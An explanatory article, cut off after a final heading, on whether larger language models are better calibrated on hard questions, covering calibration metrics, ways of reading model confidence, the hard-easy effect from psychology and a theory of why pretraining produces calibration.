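# Language model calibration, model size and question difficulty

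## What calibration, scale and difficulty mean here

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. It answers questions in the same way, and researchers can usually get some measure of its confidence in each answer. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right only 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 60%.

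Larger models look better calibrated than smaller ones. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* for models that the AI company Anthropic had trained in four sizes, and several later studies found the same. But these results are averages over many questions, and an average can improve while confidence on the hard ones stays too high, so larger models may not be better calibrated on hard questions. Testing this requires clear definitions, because researchers have measured confidence in at least three ways and difficulty in at least four.

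### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and each answer comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. We can sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. The numbers below are invented.

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
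| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |

Confidence is too high in the two lower bins and slightly too low in the top one. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mark bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

The usual one-number summary, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to neural networks, is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average absolute gap across bins, weighted by bin size:

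ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc_m is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf_m is their mean confidence. For the table, this gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05.

Because ECE takes absolute values, it cannot distinguish too much confidence from too little. For that, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrow a measure from psychology:

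overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

A negative value means underconfidence. In the example, mean confidence is 0.76 and accuracy is 0.73, so overconfidence is 0.03. Overconfidence can never be larger than the ECE, and here it is smaller because the negative gap in the top bin cancels part of the gaps in the other bins. Overconfidence needs no bins, so it is convenient for small sets of hard questions.

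ECE needs bins, and researchers choose them differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Michael and colleagues use ten of equal width, plus an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1. ECE values from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable. A more serious problem is that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, warn that a low ECE can come from confidence that merely clusters near the model's overall accuracy.

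The Brier score guards against that trick. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. If the true chance of being right is q and the reported confidence is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so reporting the true chance gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

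The second term, q(1 − q), complicates comparisons between easy and hard questions because no choice of p can reduce it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses as its baseline a model that guesses among four options and reports 25%, which scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A model that guesses between two options and reports 50% gets a worse score, 0.25, although both models are perfectly calibrated.

Ghosh and colleagues deal with this by splitting the Brier score into three parts, a method from weather forecasting. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over bins. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. For the table, the score is about 0.004 − 0.039 + 0.197 = 0.162 if every answer has its bin's mean confidence.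 Nearly all of this comes from how often the model was right rather than from miscalibration.

Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

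A model can have a perfect AUROC and still be badly calibrated. For example, if a model gets half of its questions right, with confidence 0.99 on every right answer and 0.95 on every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, and a user who rejects every answer with confidence below 0.97 catches every error. But its mean confidence is 0.97 and its accuracy is 0.50, an overconfidence of 0.47. If its confidence were 0.5 on every answer instead, its calibration would be perfect and its AUROC would fall to chance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that inflates every confidence by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. A rise in AUROC with model size therefore helps anyone who wants to filter answers, but it is not evidence of better calibration.

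### Three ways to read confidence

All of these formulas take a confidence score as given. For a language model there are several candidates.

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the question has lettered options, the token probability of "B" serves as the model's confidence in option B. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model must see the options before it chooses, so that each letter stands for a complete answer.

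Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* to show why token probabilities do not translate directly into confidence in a meaning. The probability of the right answer is spread over many sentences, so any one of them may be improbable. Researchers can multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens and correct for length, but that does not add in the probabilities of its paraphrases. Kadavath and colleagues also use a method they call P(True), in which they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

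Sampling confidence avoids the problem by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how often the same answer returns. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer, so that all the sentences that answer "Paris" count as one, and take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, ask each question 100 times and group answers by matching their text. The measure is coarse with few samples, because ten samples can only yield multiples of 10%.

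Verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes in its output. The prompt that Wei and colleagues describe includes the words "best guess, along with your confidence as a percentage". Michael and colleagues instead ask for a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question, and rescale the numbers if they do not add up to 1. Verbalized confidence is the form that ordinary users can see, and it is available even when developers keep token probabilities private. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) estimated such private probabilities from ten samples.

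It is tempting to treat these as three gauges on one tank. They aren't, and each can go wrong in its own way:

- Token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, hold a model's answer fixed and show that its token probability changes with the prompt placed in front of it. Written reasoning is an extreme case. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is nearly certain to follow, however shaky the reasoning was, as Michael and colleagues note.
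- Sampling confidence measures agreement, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cautions that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A model that has picked up a common misconception may repeat it 100 times out of 100.
- Verbalized confidence is more generated text. It can shift with the wording of the request or the scale on offer, and nothing forces it to agree with the probabilities inside the model.

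Even if larger models have better-calibrated token probabilities on questions with lettered answers, the confidence percentages they write may not be any better calibrated. Two studies may also seem to disagree about hard questions because they used different signals.

### Scale, base models and post-training

Scale here means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and the computing power used for training. These usually grow together, but the cleanest comparisons vary only one. Kadavath and colleagues studied models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens, so their comparison isolates the effect of parameter count fairly well.

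Size is harder to compare across commercial systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers were especially secretive about training data and computing power, most of all for the models thought to use the most computing power. Researchers therefore rely on weaker evidence of size, such as whether a product is the full or "mini" version, its release date or its general accuracy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation when a model is used, so a newer and better system isn't necessarily much larger.

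That later training is the other variable to separate from scale. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. Post-training can include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses; training on human preferences between responses; and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Few developers publish every stage, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) do in *Olmo 3*. They start with base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and derive an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning first. The 32-billion base model and its Instruct version are the same size, so a difference in calibration between them suggests an effect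 of post-training. Comparing a small base model with a large assistant would mix the effects of size and post-training.

### What makes a question hard

One way to measure difficulty is to use human judgments or human errors. Datasets carry labels such as school grade or an expert's rating, and some researchers count human errors directly. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, groups items by how many of three human judgments were correct. Such measures do not depend on the model under test, so the same questions count as hard for every model. Their weakness is that people and models find different questions hard.

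Questions that are easy for people can be hard for language models, and some that are hard for people are easy for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares dataset labels with the results of thousands of models. A third-grade science question about a force that pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving is in the hardest tenth for models, while a postgraduate question about a technique for depositing thin films is in the easiest tenth. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that advise a user to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car at home. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, however, solves most of the Dutch puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong.

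A model's own error rate can be used to measure how difficult questions are for it, but this measure can be circular. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions at 70% confidence and gets 70 right. If a researcher labels the 30 it missed "hard", the model's accuracy on the hard set is zero while its confidence is still 70%. The model then seems overconfident only because the researcher sorted the questions by outcome.

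There are ways round this. One is to estimate the error rate from attempts other than those used to measure calibration. Another is to let other models set the difficulty: *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) scores each question by the share of the other tested models that answer it correctly, leaving out the model under study, and *Ask-E* (2026) uses the failure rate of an independent model. Kordi and colleagues go further with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form,

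P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

where β is the question's difficulty and θ the model's ability. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is one half.

Many studies measure difficulty more coarsely, by comparing whole benchmarks and calling one hard if its average score is low. This is convenient because the scores already exist, but benchmarks also differ in other ways. For example, the question sets that Michael and colleagues use include true/false trivia and logic puzzles with five options, so even the score from blind guessing differs. A low average may also reflect how the questions were chosen. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, by keeping a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, so its difficulty is partly relative to those models. A hard benchmark also still contains easy questions, which makes its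 average a poor measure of performance on its hardest ones.

Finally, a researcher can build difficulty into the task. In LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, the model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Difficulty is one minus the best success rate that any guess could achieve, which is calculated from US life tables. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or performance, and the subject stays the same while difficulty varies. But the difficulty comes from chance and is visible in the prompt, since a margin of one year is clearly harder than a margin of twenty. An obscure factual question may be hard only because the model lacks the fact, which the wording doesn't reveal, so good calibration on LifeEval would not guarantee good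 calibration on such questions.

A question that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. In the formula above, a model of ability 0 has about a 27% chance of answering a question with β = 1 correctly, and a model of ability 3 has about an 88% chance. If a study gives both models the same "hard" questions, the larger model will be more accurate, and any drop in overconfidence may be due entirely to its higher accuracy. If the study instead selects questions that are hard for each model, it can hold accuracy level, but the two models are then answering different questions.

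## How average calibration can improve while hard questions stay miscalibrated

Suppose that a share h of the questions in a test are hard for a model and the rest are easy. The model's average overconfidence is then

average = (1 − h) × easy gap + h × hard gap

where each gap is mean confidence minus accuracy on that kind of question. A larger model can lower the average by shrinking its gap on easy questions, or simply by finding fewer questions hard. Neither requires any change in the gap on hard questions, as these invented figures show.

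| Comparison | Model | Easy gap (points) | Hard gap (points) | Share hard | Average (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains on easy questions only | Small | 20 | 40 | 50% | 30 |
| | Large | 1 | 40 | 50% | 20.5 |
| Fewer hard questions | Small | 2 | 40 | 50% | 21 |
| | Large | 2 | 40 | 20% | 9.6 |

In the upper comparison, the larger model has almost no overconfidence on easy questions but is as overconfident as the smaller model on hard ones. Its average overconfidence is therefore about a third lower. If confidence is too high in every bin, ECE equals average overconfidence, so it falls by the same amount.

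In the lower comparison, the average falls by more than half even though neither gap changes, because fewer questions are hard for the large model. Whether the large model is better calibrated on hard questions depends on which model they are hard for. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are hard for the small model, and 20 of those 50 are also hard for the large one. The large model's average overconfidence on those 50 is (30 × 2 + 20 × 40) / 50 = 17.2 points, compared with 40 for the small model. But its overconfidence is still 40 points on the 20 questions that are hard for both models.

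Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. A model that gives 70% confidence on every answer might get 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 70% and its ECE is zero, even though it is 20 points underconfident on easy questions and 20 points overconfident on hard ones. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a model states 80% confidence throughout and is right 65% of the time in one group of questions and 95% in another. The same thing can happen when confidence varies, as long as the errors cancel within each bin.

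The cancellation depends on the mix of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that calibration is always relative to a particular distribution of questions. If 80% of the questions were hard instead of half, the 70%-confident model would be right only 58% of the time, and its ECE would rise from zero to 12 points without any change in the model. A model that is well calibrated on a mixed benchmark may therefore be poorly calibrated for someone who mostly asks hard questions.

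### The ceiling on overconfidence

Confidence cannot go above 100%, so overconfidence cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to this limit. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.10, even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

The ceiling applies only to overconfidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 20% confidence on every answer has an ECE of 0.70. But for models that tend to be overconfident, rising accuracy alone lowers the highest ECE they can have.

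A model's average calibration can improve even as its confidence understates its error rate by a larger factor. A model with 80% mean confidence and 60% accuracy is 20 points overconfident. Its confidence implies a 20% error rate, but its actual error rate is 40%, twice as high. A model with 98% mean confidence and 90% accuracy is only 8 points overconfident, but its confidence implies a 2% error rate and its actual error rate is 10%, five times as high. The second model is better calibrated by the usual measure, but its confidence might be less useful for flagging its mistakes.

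Overconfidence can be much larger on hard questions than on easy ones. Confidence can exceed accuracy by up to 70 percentage points when accuracy is 30%, but by only 5 when accuracy is 95%. A model that always reports 100% confidence therefore shows a perfect hard-easy effect, with overconfidence rising by one point for every point that accuracy falls.

### Sorting questions by outcome

Even a perfectly calibrated model can appear to have a hard-easy effect if a researcher defines difficulty by the model's own mistakes. A model that answers 100 questions at 70% confidence and misses 30 is calibrated on the full set. But if those 30 are labeled hard and the other 70 easy, the model seems 70 points overconfident on the hard questions and 30 points underconfident on the easy ones.

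Few researchers would sort questions so crudely, but a milder version of the problem arises whenever the same answers are used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) illustrates it with four imaginary sets of answers. True accuracy and mean confidence are 75% in all four, but by chance the observed accuracy is 80% in two sets and 70% in the other two. The sets with 70% look harder and seem 5 points overconfident, while the sets with 80% look easier and seem 5 points underconfident. This happens because overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a chance error that lowers observed accuracy increases both apparent difficulty and apparent overconfidence, and an error that raises it decreases both.

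Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, works out when this happens. Let d be the proportion of correct answers on a test and f the mean confidence. Across several tests, the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

and a negative value is a hard-easy effect. The value is certain to be negative if mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. A judge who is perfectly calibrated on every single question meets this condition. For such a judge, d = f + ε, where ε is luck, so measured overconfidence is just −ε. A lucky test looks easy and produces apparent underconfidence.

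Random noise in the reported confidence could in principle remove the hard-easy effect by making confidence vary more. But for two-option questions whose true chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, Merkle calculates that the noise would need a variance of at least 0.167. Estimates for real people are between 0.015 and 0.03. Since perfect judges and hopeless ones both show the effect, Merkle concludes that its presence can't be used to tell how good a judge is.

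We can infer the direction of the effect from that argument, but not its size. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard deviation of its score due to luck is about 10 points on a 20-question test and about 1 point on a 2,000-question test. Luck therefore cannot explain a 20-point difference in overconfidence between two large benchmarks, though it can easily distort results for a small set of hard questions.

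Juslin and colleagues take a remedy from the psychologist Joshua Klayman and coauthors, which is to split the questions on each topic in two and use one half to estimate difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence. For language models, it is important that the two halves contain different questions, because asking the same question twice removes only the random variation from sampling. A model with a fixed misconception will give the same wrong answer both times, so the errors used to estimate difficulty would still predict the errors used to measure overconfidence.

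### The hard-easy effect in people

Psychologists developed these arguments while trying to explain human overconfidence. In the standard experiment, a person chooses between two answers to a general-knowledge question and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. Plous (1993), in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, describes people who were 65% to 70% confident when they were right about half the time. Michael and colleagues report a hard-easy effect in language models too.

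Early explanations were psychological; for example, people might search their memory mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have already chosen. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, offered a statistical alternative. They reanalysed three studies and showed that the same data could suggest either overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how it was analysed. They then reproduced both results with a model in which random error enters when people turn their underlying judgments into stated probabilities.

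Suppose equal numbers of questions have a 60%, 70% and 80% chance of being answered correctly, and the model's reported confidence is equally likely to be 10 points too low, right or 10 points too high. Answers with 90% confidence then all come from questions with an 80% chance, so they look 10 points overconfident. Answers with 50% confidence all come from questions with a 60% chance, so they look 10 points underconfident. If we group the questions by their true chance instead, the errors cancel and mean confidence matches the true chance in every group.

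This kind of noise distorts a reliability diagram, but it makes hard questions look worse than easy ones only when the ends of the confidence scale limit the errors. With two options, someone who is purely guessing has a 50% chance of being right and cannot report less than 50%. If half the reports are 10 points too high and the other half stay at 50%, mean confidence is 55%. On questions the person is certain to get right, errors can only lower the reports, and the same noise gives a mean confidence of 95%. The result is 5 points of overconfidence on the hardest questions and 5 points of underconfidence on the easiest. The switch from overconfidence to underconfidence comes at 75%, close to where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found it.

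The change from overconfidence to underconfidence should come near the middle of the confidence scale. With four options, confidence in the chosen answer runs from 25% to 100%, so the change would come at about 62.5%. Two benchmarks could therefore show it at different accuracies just because they offer different numbers of options.

Michael and colleagues favour a broader version of the statistical account, in which difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. As questions get harder, confidence therefore falls less than accuracy. If accuracy drops from 90% to 50% while confidence drops from 85% to 65%, the model goes from 5 points underconfident to 15 points overconfident.

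### How much of the human effect is an artefact

In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) did not accept that statistics alone could explain the effect. They agreed that overconfidence and accuracy should be negatively correlated for purely statistical reasons, but pointed out that mean confidence minus accuracy is the same whichever variable goes on which axis of a graph. If people are 75% confident and 68% correct, they are overconfident by 7 points either way.

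Brenner and colleagues also answered the criticism that experimenters had created overconfidence by choosing too many surprising questions, such as whether Rome or New York is further north. Most people are surprised to learn that it is Rome. To avoid this kind of selection, Griffin and Tversky had drawn pairs of US states at random and asked which state ranked higher on some attribute, such as population. People were still overconfident, and more so on the harder attributes. Brenner and colleagues also cited about 25 data sets with randomly sampled questions. Overconfidence averaged 7 points in the five data sets with accuracy of 65% or less, while underconfidence averaged 5 points in the four with accuracy above 78%. Harvey (1997) also judged that some overconfidence remains when the questions are representative.

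Juslin and colleagues replied with a review of 130 independent samples of people. In 35 of them, the experimenters had drawn questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Mean confidence was 73% both in these samples and in the other 95, but accuracy was 72% with randomly drawn questions and 64% with the rest, so overconfidence was 1 and 9 percentage points respectively.

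Part of that difference could reflect difficulty, so they also compared samples with the same accuracy, averaging 65%. In those samples, overconfidence was 5 points with random questions and 10 points with the others. The choice of questions therefore affects overconfidence, but random sampling did not remove it on hard questions.

They then tried to correct for the statistical problems, using 17 random samples from their own laboratory. Before correction, the slope of overconfidence against accuracy was −0.63, so samples with accuracy 10 points lower were about 6 points more overconfident. Correcting for the ends of the scale reduced the slope to −0.41, and splitting the questions reduced it to −0.42. Both corrections together brought it to −0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

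This is good evidence that much of the raw effect was a statistical artifact, but weaker evidence that no effect remained after correction. The 95% confidence interval on the corrected slope was ±0.27, so the data are compatible with a slope as steep as −0.47 or with no slope. The paper also advises caution because each correction brings its own assumptions.

The dispute was about whether people have a psychological bias towards overconfidence. Users of a language model care more about whether they can rely on its stated confidence, and this changes which errors count as artefacts. Chance errors in measured accuracy shrink as researchers add questions and don't predict how the model will behave next time, so a good study should remove them. Noise in the model's confidence, however, can mislead users. If a model reports 55% confidence on average when it is guessing between two options, users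 will trust it too much, whether the cause is noise or bias. Correcting for that noise would help explain the miscalibration but would hide the problem users face.

The argument about surprising questions applies more directly to language models. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, warned that perfect calibration is impossible on "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A benchmark that favours questions earlier models got wrong, as SimpleQA does to some extent, may collect questions that are deceptive to language models. If models trained on similar text share misconceptions, high overconfidence on such a benchmark may partly reflect deceptive questions rather than difficulty in general.

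### Calibration within groups

The obvious response to a misleading average is to require calibration separately for easy and hard questions. Ordinary calibration requires that

P(right | confidence = p) = p

for every confidence level p. Calibration within groups adds a condition:

P(right | confidence = p, group = g) = p

for every p and every group g. The model that is 70% confident on everything meets the first requirement and fails the second, since it is right 90% of the time in one group and 50% in the other.

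Manggala and colleagues apply this definition to question answering. They group question-answer pairs by text similarity, with each pair in one group, and then adjust the model's confidence within each group. Multicalibration is stricter and requires approximate calibration in every one of a large collection of groups, which can overlap. For example, hard questions, chemistry questions and hard chemistry questions could all be groups in the same collection.

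Researchers should group questions using information that is available without marking the model's answers, such as the topic or an independent rating of difficulty. Otherwise, "questions this model gets wrong" could be a group, and the only calibrated confidence for that group would be zero.

ECE also tends to be too high for small groups of questions. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers, all with 70% confidence, its observed accuracy will differ from 70% by about 5 points on average, by chance alone. ECE takes the absolute value of the error in each bin, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. A small set of hard questions can therefore look worse calibrated than a large set of easy ones even when the model is perfectly calibrated on both. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, avoids this upward bias but can still hide opposite errors at different confidence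 levels, so a reliability diagram is worth adding when a group is large enough.

A test of whether larger models are better calibrated on hard questions should measure difficulty independently of the answers it scores, report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of difficulty, and give every model size the same questions. Some of those questions need to be hard even for the largest model. Otherwise the test can show that the larger model can answer questions that were hard for the smaller one, but not how well calibrated it is on questions that are hard for it.

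It should also report confidence and accuracy separately, because

change in overconfidence = change in confidence − change in accuracy

Suppose a small model is 80% confident and 40% accurate on a set of hard questions. One larger model is 80% confident and 60% accurate on them, and another is 60% confident and 40% accurate. Both larger models are overconfident by 20 points, half the small model's 40. The first improves on the small model by answering more questions correctly, and the second by being less confident.

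## Why pretraining should produce calibration, and what the theory says about size and difficulty

Pretraining adjusts the model to make the actual text more probable, with no explicit reward for accurate confidence. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual text). The loss on a piece of text is 0.36 if the model gave it a probability of 0.7, and 1.20 if the model gave it 0.3.

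It isn't obvious why pretraining should lead to calibrated answers, especially when the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that calibration is a by-product of minimizing loss. In their account, a simple adjustment could lower a miscalibrated model's loss, so a well-trained model should already be calibrated.

### The argument from easy gains

The argument uses sampling confidence, with responses grouped by meaning. The model's confidence is the total probability of the responses in its most probable group, such as those that mean "Paris", and the model counts as right if that group's answer is correct.

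Now suppose that on questions where its confidence is 70%, the model is right only 60% of the time. There is an easy repair. Whenever confidence is 70%, multiply the probability of every response in the top group by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The top group falls from 70% to 60% and everything else rises from 30% to 40%. The average loss on these questions falls by

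0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023

Correcting miscalibration requires only the model's own confidence, not new facts about the world. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should therefore achieve this easy improvement.

A language model, however, writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, which might be "It's" or "The". This requires some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up with a "Paris" answer, not how likely Paris is to be correct. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. That is plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a mathematics problem that takes a page of working to solve.

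### Proof and conjecture

One step of this argument has a full proof. Write c for the model's confidence in its top group of answers, and let r be 1 if that group is right and 0 if it is wrong. An adjustment τ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence level. It multiplies the probability of every response in the top group by exp(τ(c)) and then rescales. The theorem states that

E[r | c] = c for every c ⇔ L(p) ≤ L(p_τ) for every τ

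where E[r | c] is the accuracy at confidence c, L(p) is the model's average loss, and L(p_τ) is its loss after the adjustment. In words, a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss on those questions. This holds for any model and any way of grouping answers.

To prove this, we apply an adjustment τ gradually. The loss at first changes at a rate equal to the average of τ(c) × (c − r). For a calibrated model this rate is zero for any τ, and because the loss is convex, a larger adjustment can't reduce the loss either. If the model is overconfident at some confidence level, a negative τ at that level makes the rate negative, so the loss falls.

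Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version. For cross-entropy, it implies that the best adjustment lowers the loss by at least twice the square of the calibration error. For a 10-point error, the reduction is at least 0.02, close to the 0.023 in the example, but for a 2-point error it may be as little as 0.0008. The pressure to fix miscalibration weakens quickly as the errors get smaller.

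For the token-by-token problem they have a partial result. Let g be the chance that the response ends in the top group if a given token comes next. The adjusted model then satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (exp(τ(c)) − 1) × g]

In the example, exp(τ(c)) is 0.643. The repair multiplies a token's probability by 0.643 if the token makes a "Paris" answer certain, by 1 if it rules that answer out, and by 0.75 if, like "The", it leaves the chance at 70%. So a model that can compute c and g needs only a little extra computation to make the repair. This proves that the repair is easy to represent, but not that training will find it.

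The remaining step assumes that base models have already made every improvement that would be easy for them to learn. An earlier theorem by Jarosław Błasiok and coauthors gives this assumption some support, as does the usual way of training language models. Developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often train past that point, which may be why some of them are severely overconfident.

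The argument does not involve model size. A small model has a higher loss than a large one because it has learned less, but it can still be calibrated about what it has learned.

### Experiments on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions:

- GSM8K, grade-school mathematics problems
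- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, general trivia
- SimpleQA, the short factual questions that OpenAI selected for being hard for its own models

Each prompt included five solved examples. Depending on the run, the examples showed the model how to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question, for up to 10,000 questions per dataset. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

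Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the Qwen3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had calibration errors of about 0.03 or less. Accuracy, used as a broader stand-in for scale, showed no correlation with calibration error on any of the four datasets. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions, including a study by Kadavath and colleagues, found that calibration improved with size, so the benefit of scale may depend on how researchers measure confidence.

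The SimpleQA result is the most informative about hard questions. A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its ECE, so a model that is rarely right and has a small ECE must have low average confidence. This means that when base models lacked a fact, their 50 answers tended to differ from one another.

Sampling makes good calibration on SimpleQA harder to achieve, and so more impressive, because it inflates measured confidence. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 20 answers, one of them correct. Its true confidence is 5%, but by chance the most common answer will typically appear about six times in 50 samples, for a measured confidence of 12%. The inflation is greatest where answers are most scattered, which tends to be on hard questions.

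The researchers also tested the condition behind the prediction. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a small add-on for each to predict the model's distribution of final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted badly, the original model also tended to be badly calibrated. Most of the bad cases involved step-by-step reasoning, but one was the 0.5-billion model answering in full sentences. Size may therefore matter indirectly, if a very small model cannot predict its own answers when the phrasing is more complicated, but this is only one case, on easy mathematics.

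Reasoning step by step made base models underconfident on both mathematics sets. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but many attempts went wrong. If 35 of 50 attempts reach the correct answer on every problem, sampling confidence is 70% but accuracy is 100%. On OpenMathInstruct-2, calibration error was 0.09 for the smallest Qwen3 base model and at least 0.20 for those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the larger models were worse calibrated.

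Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. This is consistent with the hard-easy effect, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two datasets, which differ in more than difficulty.

### Hard questions inside a dataset

The theorem concerns calibration over a whole distribution of questions and does not guarantee calibration on the hard ones. This is an inference from the adjustments, which depend only on confidence. The model from the previous section is 70% confident on every question, which is too low for easy questions and too high for hard ones. If these errors cancel out, no adjustment based only on confidence can lower its loss. To lower it, the model would have to be less confident on hard questions than on easy ones.

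Nakkiran and colleagues extend the same reasoning to calibration within each of several groups of questions, a form of multicalibration. They expect a model to achieve this if it can predict its own answers and tell which group a question belongs to. They think the second condition holds for their four datasets, which are easy to tell apart.

Hard questions do not always look different from easy ones. A competition problem usually looks harder than a grade-school one, but nothing in the wording of a question about where potatoes come from shows that most people get it wrong. If the extension is right, miscalibration in base models should remain mainly on hard questions that look easy. It could also remain on rare kinds of question, because a 10-point error on questions that make up 1% of the data may add as little as 0.0002 to the average loss.

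Model size could therefore matter in a way that the basic theory leaves out. A larger model may recognise more kinds of difficulty, which would make it better calibrated on hard questions even if its average calibration hardly changed. The experiments don't test this, because they measure calibration on whole datasets without splitting the questions by difficulty.

### Questions unlike the training text

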